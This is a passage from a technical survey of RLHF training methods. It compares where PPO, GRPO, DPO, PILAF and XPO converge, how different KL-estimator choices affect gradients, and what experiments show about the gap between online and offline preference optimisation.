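Both functions are zero only at d = 0, so they have the same optimum if the policy can represent π*. f-DPO, by contrast, changes the penalty for moving away from π_ref, and so changes the target. The new loss penalises a response more for being too rare than for being too common by the same factor. When that factor is e³ (about 20), the loss is 16.1 for a response that is too rare and 2.05 for one that is too common. The squared loss is 4.5 in both cases.

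On a synthetic grid designed to test coverage, the forward-KL loss found more of the target's peaks than the squared loss did. Fawkes and Hartford also report that training language models with losses of this kind on slightly outdated samples produced more varied policies.

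## Does training actually reach the shared optimum?

A training run can end at a point other than the objective's optimum, either because its average update is zero there or because a developer stops it. The update may follow the gradient of a different function, the gradient may become too small to make progress, or the policy may never sample the responses it needs to learn about.

### PPO's approximations

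PPO works in rounds. In each round, it samples responses from the current policy, π_old, and gives each one the score r − β·log(π_old/π_ref). It subtracts a baseline, the score it expected, to get the response's advantage A. It then takes several gradient steps to increase the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ)·A ), where ρ = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)

and clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a response with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as likely, the objective gives no reason to raise it further in that round.

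PPO needs a limit like this because it holds the scores fixed during a round. In the running example, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, the advantages at π_ref are (−0.7, 0.3, 1.3). Without clipping, the best policy for that round would always answer C.

With exact advantages, clipping doesn't change where PPO settles. Each round starts at ρ = 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. At the RLHF optimum, every response has the same penalised score, β·log Z, so all advantages are zero and the policy stays put. But clipping does slow training down. If ε = 0.2 and no response exceeds the limit, C needs at least six rounds to go from 0.2 to 0.529. A response that should become e^10 times as likely needs about 55. (Implementations usually clip each token's ratio, so a whole response can change faster than this.)

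Errors in the learned value function, which supplies the baseline, can change the policy that training reaches. An error that depends only on the prompt cancels, as errors in Z did in the previous section. But PPO often makes updates less noisy by using the predicted value of a partial response in place of the eventual score, and errors in that prediction may not cancel. In the earlier two-token version of the example, the correct soft value after "Try" is 1.039. If the value function kept predicting 0.5 and PPO relied on it entirely, the policy would begin with "Try" 58.6% of the time instead of 70.8%, and C's final probability would be 0.438 instead of 0.529.

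Stopping training early tends to have a similar effect to using a larger β. For the exact regression updates in the previous section, with the KL penalty in the reward and η = 0.5, the two are equivalent. After two rounds, for example, the policy is (0.246, 0.313, 0.441), which is the RLHF optimum for β = 1.33. PPO follows a less regular path, so stopping it early may produce a policy that isn't optimal for any β.

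A run can also stall on its own before it reaches the optimum. The gradient is the average of (score − mean score)·∇log π over the policy's responses, so it is small when those responses all get similar scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a corresponding upper bound on the gradient of the KL-regularised objective. Suppose the better of two responses starts with a probability of 0.001, the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.1. The RLHF optimum gives that response a probability of 0.957, but the initial gradient on its logit is about 250 times smaller than if the two responses had started out equally likely. The gradient also vanishes at the optimum, so a flat training curve could mean either that the run has reached the optimum or that it has stalled.

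Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, criticise PPO for being heuristically motivated and handling the KL penalty in an ad hoc way. They derive a method that learns token values directly and show that, in a specific sense, it is equivalent to a version of PPO. On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, the method matched PPO on the RLHF objective, but language-model judges consistently preferred its answers, which suggests that policies with equal scores on the objective can still differ in quality.

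### Sound estimates of KL with the wrong gradient

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all responses, so developers estimate it from samples. Let z = log(π/π_ref) for a sampled response. The usual estimators are

- k1 = z
- k2 = z²/2
- k3 = e^(−z) − 1 + z.

The average of k1 over responses from π is KL(π ‖ π_ref) by definition. k3 has the same average because e^(−z) = π_ref/π averages to 1. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1 when the policies are close, which makes it attractive for measuring the KL.

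Training needs the gradient, however, and the policy affects the average in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often each response occurs. The full gradient is therefore the average of

∇k + k·∇log π.

Adding k to the loss and differentiating on fixed samples gives only the first term. Subtracting k from the reward, as PPO does with k1, gives only the second. For k1, the first term averages to zero, so the reward version is correct and the loss version has no regularising effect.

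| Estimator | Average at the RLHF optimum, where the KL is 0.323 | Expected gradient in the loss | Expected gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.323 | Zero | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| k2 | 0.345 | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Neither KL's gradient |
| k3 | 0.323 | ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

The best estimator for measuring the KL divergence is therefore not the best one to use in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that k2 has the right gradient in the loss, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence. GRPO uses k3 in the loss, which penalises the KL divergence in the other direction. The gradient of k3 multiplies ∇log π by 1 − π_ref/π, whereas that of k2 multiplies it by log(π/π_ref). This factor sets how strongly the penalty pulls a response's probability back towards its value under π_ref. For a response that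 has become 100 times as likely as under π_ref, the factor is 0.99 with k3 and 4.6 with k2. For one that has become 100 times less likely, it is −99 with k3 and −4.6 with k2.

Using k3 in the reward is worse. Because k3 is positive whenever π and π_ref differ, it penalises even a response that has already become too rare, making it rarer still. Near π_ref, the two gradients in the table almost cancel, leaving hardly any penalty.

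Small implementation details can greatly change the fixed point. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes a PPO implementation, AlpacaFarm, that replaces negative values of k1 with zero to reduce variance. If we do this to whole responses in the running example, nothing keeps A's probability above zero, and the policy settles at (0, 0.356, 0.644).

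The k2 result also depends on treating the whole response as one action, as Liu and colleagues do. If a developer instead adds z²/2 for each token separately, the gradient for an early token leaves out the KL penalties that later tokens will incur. In the example with "Try", "Wait" and the follow-up words, the policy then begins with "Try" 79% of the time instead of 71%, and C's probability settles at 0.592.

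All these gradients assume samples from the current policy. With samples from an older policy, each response needs a weight to correct for the change in policy, and Liu and colleagues point out that implementations with the KL term in the loss commonly omit this weight. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, examine which weights make each KL variant exact on older samples. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives corrected losses for both directions of KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses another remedy, reporting the value of k3 but training with the gradient of k2, which is still biased on older samples.

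Experiments partly support the theory. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on fresh samples with β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost identical to those with no penalty. With k2 in the loss, the model stayed closer to π_ref and its rewards varied less than with k3.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with automatically checked answers.

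| Set-up | Correct expected gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

The set-up with the correct gradient also led to better accuracy on maths and college science questions. But training with k3 in the loss was stable despite its bias, so stability is not evidence that a method is approaching the RLHF optimum.

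### Where GRPO settles

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, has no value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each advantage as

A = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

GRPO clips updates as PPO does and adds the k3 estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policies at which this training settles. They ignore clipping, which is reasonable for a fixed point because the old and new policies are the same there.

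Let P(y) be the average advantage of response y when the rest of its group comes from the current policy. Since k3 in the loss has the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), a response with positive probability satisfies, at the fixed point,

P(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = a constant for each prompt.

Multiplying by π(y) and summing over responses gives the constant. Advantages average to zero within each group, so the constant is β, and

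π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − P(y)/β).

RLHF multiplies π_ref by an exponential function of reward, while GRPO multiplies it by 1/(1 − P/β), where P is the response's advantage. The two functions nearly agree when advantages are small. But when P/β = −5, GRPO leaves a response with one sixth of its reference probability, while exp(−5) would leave it with less than 1%. P must also stay below β, so the policy has to shift towards good responses until none has an advantage of β or more.

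In very large groups, P(y) is (r(y) − mean reward)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the current policy. Dividing by σ has the same effect on the fixed point as replacing β with βσ, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on responses with similar rewards. PPO implementations often divide by a standard deviation too, but usually after combining the reward and the KL penalty. That rescales the whole update and does not change the fixed point.

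The table separates the two changes in the running example, with β = 1 and very large groups.

| Penalty | Reward divided by σ? | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in RLHF | No | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | No | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Yes | (0.056, 0.194, 0.750) |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π), as in GRPO | Yes | (0.172, 0.186, 0.642) |

Correcting only the KL term therefore moves GRPO further from RLHF here. It can also create several fixed points, as Vojnovic and Yun show for questions with two answers. In the third row, training starts at u = 0 and moves through policies of the form π_ref·exp(u·r) until it reaches the policy shown. If it started further along this path, with the probability of C above about 83%, σ would shrink too fast for the penalty to compensate, and the policy would drift towards always answering C.

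Dividing by σ also removes information about how much better one answer is than another. The next table shows the final probability of the better of two answers, again with β = 1.

| Method | Reference probability 1% | Reference probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reward gap 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| RLHF, reward gap 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% |
| GRPO, groups of two, any gap | 10.0% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, very large groups, any gap | 51.0% | 85.4% |

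With groups of two, GRPO's advantage depends only on which response has the higher reward. This gives GRPO the same kind of reward term as Nash learning, so the group size affects the target as well as the noise.

With very large groups and β = 1, GRPO's fixed point gives the better answer a probability of at least half, however rare it is under π_ref, but real training may never reach that point. If the better answer has a probability of 0.01%, more than 99.9% of groups of eight won't contain it, and a group with identical rewards has zero advantages. The choice of formula also matters less with the small penalties common in practice. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a popular training library, GRPO with very large groups gives the better of two answers a probability of at least 99.8%. RLHF with a reward gap of 1 would give it at least as much probability unless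 it was extremely rare under π_ref.

To recover the RLHF form, a developer can stop dividing by σ and weight the k3 term by π/π_old, which supplies the missing part of its gradient. A small difference remains because the group mean includes each response's own reward, which multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With groups of eight, the fixed point is the RLHF optimum for 1.14β.

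### How the sampler sets DPO's speed

Under ideal conditions, DPO has the same population optimum as RLHF, but how fast it converges depends on which pairs it compares. The first section gave the convergence rates that Shi and colleagues proved in their study of samplers. An algebraic identity explains why the rates differ.

Let Δr be the true reward gap of a pair and u the implicit one. DPO's update is proportional to σ(Δr) − σ(u), which is close to σ′(u)·(Δr − u) when the error is small. The factor σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, 0.25 at a gap of zero and only 0.018 at a gap of 4. DPO therefore corrects errors on lopsided pairs more slowly. To compensate, one can sample each pair in proportion to

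1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u).

The constant 2 corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly. The exponential terms correspond to pairs with one response drawn from a distribution tilted towards high implicit reward and the other from one tilted towards low implicit reward. Mixing the two kinds of pair in the right proportions cancels the slope. With a suitable learning rate, one step then removes the first-order error and leaves only a term of the order of the error squared.

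After T steps, the error in any reward gap is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the mixture based on implicit rewards. The bound is 0.5^(2^T − 1) with a mixture based on the true rewards, but a developer wouldn't know those. After five steps, the bound for the implicit-reward mixture is 0.0000002, compared with 0.07 for uniform pairs. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for uniform sampling in an example with three responses, so it is limited to the slower kind of convergence.

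The upper bounds assume the idealised setting from the first section (the "tabular softmax" case with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1). They also assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training starts at π_ref with a learning rate of 1/(β²·number of responses).

With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers reach an error of at most 14 times the noise scale if the noise is small enough. For the practical version, this bound also requires the algorithm to discard some pairs with large implicit gaps. Shi and colleagues leave open what uniform sampling achieves with noise.

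The language-model version replaces uniform sampling with sampling from the current policy and approximates the tilted distributions by combining the logits of π and π_ref. The experiments used the Safe-RLHF dataset, with three rounds of training and three random seeds. A reward model provided the preference labels and also evaluated the results.

| Method | Win rate against π_ref, Safe-RLHF | Win rate against π_ref, Iterative-Prompt |
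|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs from π_ref | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| DPO on pairs from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The abstract reports an improvement of over 7.4% on Safe-RLHF, which is the difference in percentage points between the first and last rows. Most of that gain comes from using the current policy at all. The mixture adds 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on the second dataset, where results varied by more than 0.9 points between seeds.

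### PILAF's approximate RLHF gradient

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to remove an extra factor from the gradient of online DPO. As an earlier section explained, the RLHF gradient is the gradient of a squared error in reward gaps, averaged over pairs from the current policy π. Online DPO on such pairs has the extra factor σ′(u). PILAF removes it by drawing about half its pairs from π and half from two tilted versions of π, proportional to π·exp(implicit reward) and π·exp(−implicit reward).

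Under the exact version of this sampler, Feng and colleagues prove that

∇(DPO loss) = −(β/Z̄)·∇J + T₂,

where Z̄ is a positive constant at each step and T₂ is a second-order error. To see how large T₂ can be, compare the correction RLHF would make on a pair, Δr − u, with the one PILAF makes, [σ(Δr) − σ(u)]/σ′(u).

| True gap Δr | Implicit gap u | RLHF correction | PILAF correction |
|---|---|---|---|
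| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | −27.3 |

If the policy class contains the RLHF optimum, T₂ is zero there and doesn't move training away from it. If the class is too small to contain the optimum, the errors Δr − u don't go to zero even at the best available policy, so T₂ remains and can change where training ends.

In the earlier example with rewards (12, 12, 0) and probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), the best policies are far from θ = 0. Near θ = 0, the RLHF gradient is proportional to 18θ, so any small disturbance grows. PILAF's corrections level off at about 2 on the pairs with a reward gap of 12, so its gradient on the same scale is −2θ, which pushes the policy back to θ = 0. Choosing different pairs can't make the policy able to express rewards that its parameters rule out.

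Feng and colleagues tested PILAF by training Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1, using a separate reward model in place of human raters. Unusually, they report the RLHF objective J itself. In "iterative" runs, they collect a large batch of comparisons before training, while in "online" runs they collect new ones at every step. The hybrid method pairs a response from π with one from π_ref and uses a modified loss.

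| Sampler | J, iterative | J, online |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the online runs, ordinary sampling reached almost the same reward as PILAF but with a KL divergence of 21.5, compared with PILAF's 15.4. The gap was wider when both started from a model that had overfitted to old data. In that case, ordinary sampling moved quickly away from π_ref with diminishing gains in reward, while PILAF ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL.

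All the runs except the hybrid ones, which modified the loss, used the same DPO loss and the same β, but they ended at policies with different values of J. The experiment doesn't show how far any of them was from the optimum, since nobody knows the highest possible J. PILAF needs about 1.5 times as much computation to generate each pair. The practical algorithm drops the normalising constants and tilts each token separately, so the theorem covers only an idealised version of it.

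### Responses that training never tries

Exact gradients include every response, however rare, but a language model learns only from the responses it samples. A good response that it almost never produces may therefore never affect training.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can fail to reach the RLHF optimum for many rounds, even with only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy, π_ref, that makes the better response very rare. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds then scores at least 1/8 below the RLHF optimum. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The optimum still strongly favours the better response, because a small β lets the reward outweigh π_ref. Xie and colleagues note that PPO has the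 same weakness, since it also samples from its own policy.

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), changes online DPO in two ways. It draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from π_ref. It also adds to the DPO loss

α·(sum of log π over the responses drawn from π_ref).

Minimising this term shifts probability from responses that π_ref produces often to others. If one of these is bad, the next comparisons reveal it and the DPO term corrects the policy.

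With a fixed α, the bonus would shift the population optimum away from that of RLHF. Xie and colleagues make α proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so the shift disappears in longer runs. They prove that the best policy XPO finds falls short of the best RLHF score by at most about

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√( C·log|Π| / T ),

ignoring logarithmic factors in T and the allowed probability of failure. R is the range of total rewards, V limits the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. C measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover every policy in the class. It is at most 2 when there are two responses, no matter how rarely π_ref gives the better one. Earlier guarantees for online methods depend on the coverage of π_ref itself, which can be exponentially worse when β is small.

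The theorem requires Bradley–Terry preferences, deterministic transitions and a policy class that contains the RLHF optimum. It also assumes each round finds the exact minimum of the new loss. The bonus makes that loss non-convex, so gradient descent may get stuck, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. In a preliminary 2024 experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO that don't deliberately explore, while using much less preference data.

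## Do trained models behave as the equivalence predicts?

If two methods reach the same solution, models trained with them on the same preference data should be about equally good. Researchers have tested this many times since 2023 and have usually found that one method produces better models, though not always the same method. A difference in quality doesn't refute the equivalence, because real training breaks several of its assumptions at once. The most useful experiments change one thing at a time, which helps identify the assumption responsible for the difference.

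### The first comparisons, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. The same classifier labelled the preference pairs. The researchers did 22 training runs with several methods and settings, measuring reward and KL divergence from π_ref every 100 steps. DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's score instead of a learned reward.

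This result is more informative about PPO than about DPO. Both methods trained the same network, so PPO could have produced a policy with more reward at the same KL divergence. PPO with the true reward had therefore not reached the optimum of its own objective.

On forum-post summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

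The ranking reversed in 2024, when *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al.) found that PPO worked much better with normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all the paper's experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. The paper's most prominent figure, an improvement from 16.4% to 22.4% on the programming benchmark CodeContest, compares PPO with an older system, AlphaCode, not with DPO.

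Because the reference model moves, training can also go further than the RLHF optimum for the original π_ref, as it does with repeated rounds of REBEL, so PPO's lead may come partly from a different target.

Like Song and colleagues, Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to responses that nobody compared. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such responses rare.

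*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across many datasets and evaluations, and tried better reward models and different training prompts for PPO. DPO can't use either of these directly. Any gain from them would be a practical reason to choose RLHF, but it wouldn't test the equivalence, because the two methods would no longer be using the same information.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to remove the difference between algorithms. Offline training used a fixed dataset, while online training sampled pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on that same dataset. They measured quality with a separate "golden" preference model and compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

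Online training did better than offline training on all four datasets, with the largest differences in peak quality on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning probably doesn't explain this, because the online results came from one group of settings, while the offline results were pooled from many. Models trained either way got worse once they had moved far enough from the starting model, which suggests they were exploiting errors in the data or the preference model.

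IPO's optimum depends on which responses each response is compared with, so the online and offline versions had different targets. But in the earlier calculations, that difference was small when preferences followed Bradley–Terry. Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations, including poor coverage, low-quality responses in the dataset, the form of the loss and the size of the policy. None convincingly explained the gap, although offline training improved when the pairs came from a policy close to the starting one. They also found that offline policies were better than online ones at predicting which response would be preferred, but wrote worse responses.

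### The same optimiser, data and starting point

Swamy and colleagues, who had proved that the two approaches agree under ideal conditions, looked for the cause of the gap in 2025. They used DPO as the optimiser for both approaches, so that PPO's details couldn't affect the result. The task was again to summarise forum posts, with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

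- Fine-tune the model on 117,000 examples to get the starting policy.
- For offline DPO, train this policy for one epoch on about 93,000 human comparisons.
- Train a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same policy.
- For online DPO, sample 25 summaries for each prompt, rank them with the reward model, and train on pairs made of the best and the worst.

Online and offline DPO were trained for the same number of gradient steps, with three random seeds each. GPT-4o judged their summaries on 600 test prompts, and online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly the same when training used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A weak baseline doesn't seem to be the cause, because offline DPO had been tuned until it scored well above the results in earlier papers.

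A round of online DPO improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, and it did better than a second epoch of offline training. This is puzzling because the reward model was trained only on the same comparisons, so its rankings can't contain new information about what people want.

To check that online DPO wasn't just exploiting GPT-4o's biases, the researchers also measured how well each policy fit the recorded preferences, with a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples. The extra online round improved this measure too. Offline DPO's loss has no separate penalty on fresh samples, so the improvement doesn't prove that the offline run missed the minimum of its own loss.

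### Testing the explanations

Responses from the current policy may be more useful for training, as Tang and colleagues concluded. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the responses help when a reward model trained on the old data supplies the labels. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. However, their objection is about whether the responses add information, and a language model trained for a limited time may still benefit from relevant examples that work out what the existing information implies.

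A second explanation, from Song and colleagues, is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to π_ref. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But adding a KL penalty on fresh samples doesn't completely close the gap, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy.

Online training might also make optimisation easier. Extra examples can reduce the computation a problem needs even when they add no information, much as a half-filled Sudoku is easier than one with the minimum number of clues. If online samples work like this, adding more should help. One experiment tested this by also generating and ranking summaries for the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate hardly changed. This is evidence against a steady benefit from extra samples, though the first batch could already have provided most of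 the benefit.

The human comparisons came from many different models, and a reward model might make better use of such varied data than a policy does. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset by sampling two summaries per prompt from the starting policy and asking GPT-4o to choose between them. Online DPO from the starting policy now only matched offline DPO. But further training the offline model with a round of online DPO still improved it, so the researchers concluded that varied data wasn't the main cause.

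Finally, reward models might generalise better than policies to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward function with the same underlying network:

- an ordinary reward model, which scores the whole response at once
- a token-wise reward, which adds up a policy's log-probabilities for the tokens
- DPO's implicit reward, which is also token-wise but divides by π_ref.

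The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human preferences best, followed by the token-wise reward and then DPO's implicit reward. Each was also used to pick the best of N sampled summaries, and as N grew, the win rates followed the same order. The ordinary reward model's advantage appeared even on data like its training data, so it wasn't limited to unfamiliar responses.

These accuracies help reconcile the experiments with the theorem, which requires the reward model and the policy to be able to express the same reward functions. Even if they could, training might not produce the same function in both.

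### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on what they call a generation–verification gap, the difference between producing an answer and checking one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check whether a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the correct turn at every junction.

An ordinary reward model can learn the simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the complicated policy that follows from it. DPO has to learn that policy, including the value of everything that might come next, directly from the same comparisons.

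Their Theorem 3.1 makes part of this precise. Let S be any set of reward functions, and let Π_S contain the best policy for each of them. Suppose we fit a reward function from S and then find its best policy by reinforcement learning. Under two assumptions, the result is the same as choosing the policy in Π_S that fits the comparisons best:

- The policy class contains the exact optimum for the fitted reward.
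- The policy that best fits the comparisons has an implicit reward in S.

Like Theorem 2.2, this theorem uses β = 1 and no reference policy, so a policy's implicit reward is its log-probability. By the first assumption, the implicit reward of the policy from reinforcement learning equals the fitted reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy predicts people's choices as well as the fitted reward does. No other policy in Π_S can predict them better, because its implicit reward is also in S by the second assumption, and the fitted reward is the best fit in S.

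The running example shows how such a restriction can help. Suppose people compare only A and B, with log-odds of 1 in favour of B, and S contains only evenly spaced rewards (0, c, 2c). The best fit has c = 1, so C gets a reward of 2 although nobody evaluated it. The policy is then (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), whether we fit the reward first and then optimise the policy or search Π_S directly. A search over all policies would leave the probability of C undetermined.

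The same restriction does harm if it is wrong. If C's true reward were −1, C would be the worst response, but the policy would still give it a probability of 66.5%.

Theorem 3.1 holds for any S, simple or not, so it doesn't show that a large reward model will learn a simple reward. To support that claim, Swamy and colleagues rely on other research suggesting that neural networks tend to find simpler functions first and need fewer examples to learn them. Their explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy everywhere.

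They tested the account in three ways, first by varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy.

The next experiment simplified the policy's task by asking for two-word summaries. An online round on top of offline DPO now raised the win rate by at most about 1%. With 600 test prompts, the win rate has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so there may have been no improvement.

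The third test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, to label and evaluate summaries. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A reward model would need the human-written summary to score others exactly, and having it would make it easy to write a perfect summary. The online round did not improve the results, while a second epoch of offline DPO improved them slightly.

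### What these tests leave open

All three results fit the generation–verification account, but the last two also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the comparisons cover a larger share of them, which should also narrow the gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may be inaccurate because it doesn't have access to the human-written summary. In that case, training on its rankings wouldn't help, whatever causes the usual gap.

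The result with narrower data is harder to explain by the simplicity of the reward alone. Online DPO from the starting policy lost its advantage once the offline pairs also came from that policy, even though the task and the models stayed the same. If simplicity were the whole explanation, the reward model should still have helped. The result fits better with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training improves when its pairs come from a policy close to the starting one.

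Online DPO still improved the offline model in that experiment, but the extra round also changed the reference policy. Offline DPO used the starting policy as π_ref, while the online round used the offline model. Two exact rounds with the same reward would therefore reach the RLHF optimum for half the KL penalty coefficient. The second epoch of offline DPO isn't a matching control because it kept the original reference. A matching control would be an extra offline round that also used the offline model as π_ref.

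The pairs differed in other ways. Online DPO always treated the summary with the highest score as the winner, so its labels never disagreed, and the final policy depended on the number of training steps as well as on β. Online DPO also sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and multiplied the logits by ten in its loss to match, so the same β and learning rate may not have the same effect in the two versions.

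A policy with too little capacity could also produce a gap, as Shi and colleagues found when they deliberately weakened either the policy or the reward model. Swamy and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule out the other explanations, but they found the least evidence against their own. They predict a larger gap in tasks that need long-range planning, such as conversations and tool use.

### How often to collect new samples

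Online DPO in these experiments wasn't online in the usual sense, because Swamy and colleagues sampled all the summaries once, before training began. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call almost the same procedure offline DPO. They sampled responses from the starting model, scored them with a reward model or an answer checker, and trained on the resulting pairs. They then varied how often the sampling model was updated to match the one in training:

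- never, for offline DPO
- every 5, 10 or 100 steps, for semi-online DPO
- every step, for online DPO and GRPO.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. For general user requests, each pair contained the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 set of maths problems and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

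| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from updating the sampling model at all. Offline and online DPO used the same source of rewards, so the difference between them can't come from learning a reward first, and fresh samples must help in their own right. One likely reason is that as the policy changes, fixed pairs stop covering its outputs, while fresh pairs expose its new mistakes.

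The samples don't have to come from the latest version of the model. On maths, semi-online DPO scored 58.9% when the sampling model was updated every 100 steps, about the same as online DPO. The same interval made training unstable on general requests, but updating every five steps gave 49.8% on Arena-Hard, close to the online result. Less frequent updates are useful in practice because sampling can run ahead of training.

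Online DPO and GRPO scored nearly the same on maths, where the standard errors were above one percentage point. On chat, the ranking depended on the benchmark and the judge. GRPO was about four points ahead on Arena-Hard and about four behind on AlpacaEval, where the gap grew to eight points with an older GPT-4 model as the judge.

This similarity isn't evidence that DPO and GRPO share an optimum. A correct solution always beats an incorrect one in the DPO pairs, so the DPO loss has no finite minimum, whereas the KL penalty gives GRPO a different, finite target. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated DPO's reference policy along with the sampling model. When they kept the reference policy fixed in maths training, responses could become extremely short, and performance fell.

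Changing the loss made less difference than using fresh samples. Maths performance did not improve substantially from pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, adding an imitation term for the chosen solution, or combining the DPO and GRPO losses.

### When the choice of loss matters

As shown earlier, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO generally have different population optima. If trained models reached those optima, we might expect clear differences between the models. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight offline losses, giving each the same opportunity for tuning. They first fine-tuned a model on good answers, then trained it with each loss, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates.

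This protocol required changes to ORPO and a related method, ASFT, which both normally combine imitation and preference learning in one stage and have no β. Moving the imitation term into a separate first stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. On forum-post summaries, tuning the β added to each loss improved ORPO by 7 percentage points and ASFT by 43. The effect of such choices could easily be larger than a published lead for one loss over another.

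The next table gives results after tuning. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down separately.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3-billion-parameter Llama | Arena-Hard, 8-billion-parameter Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
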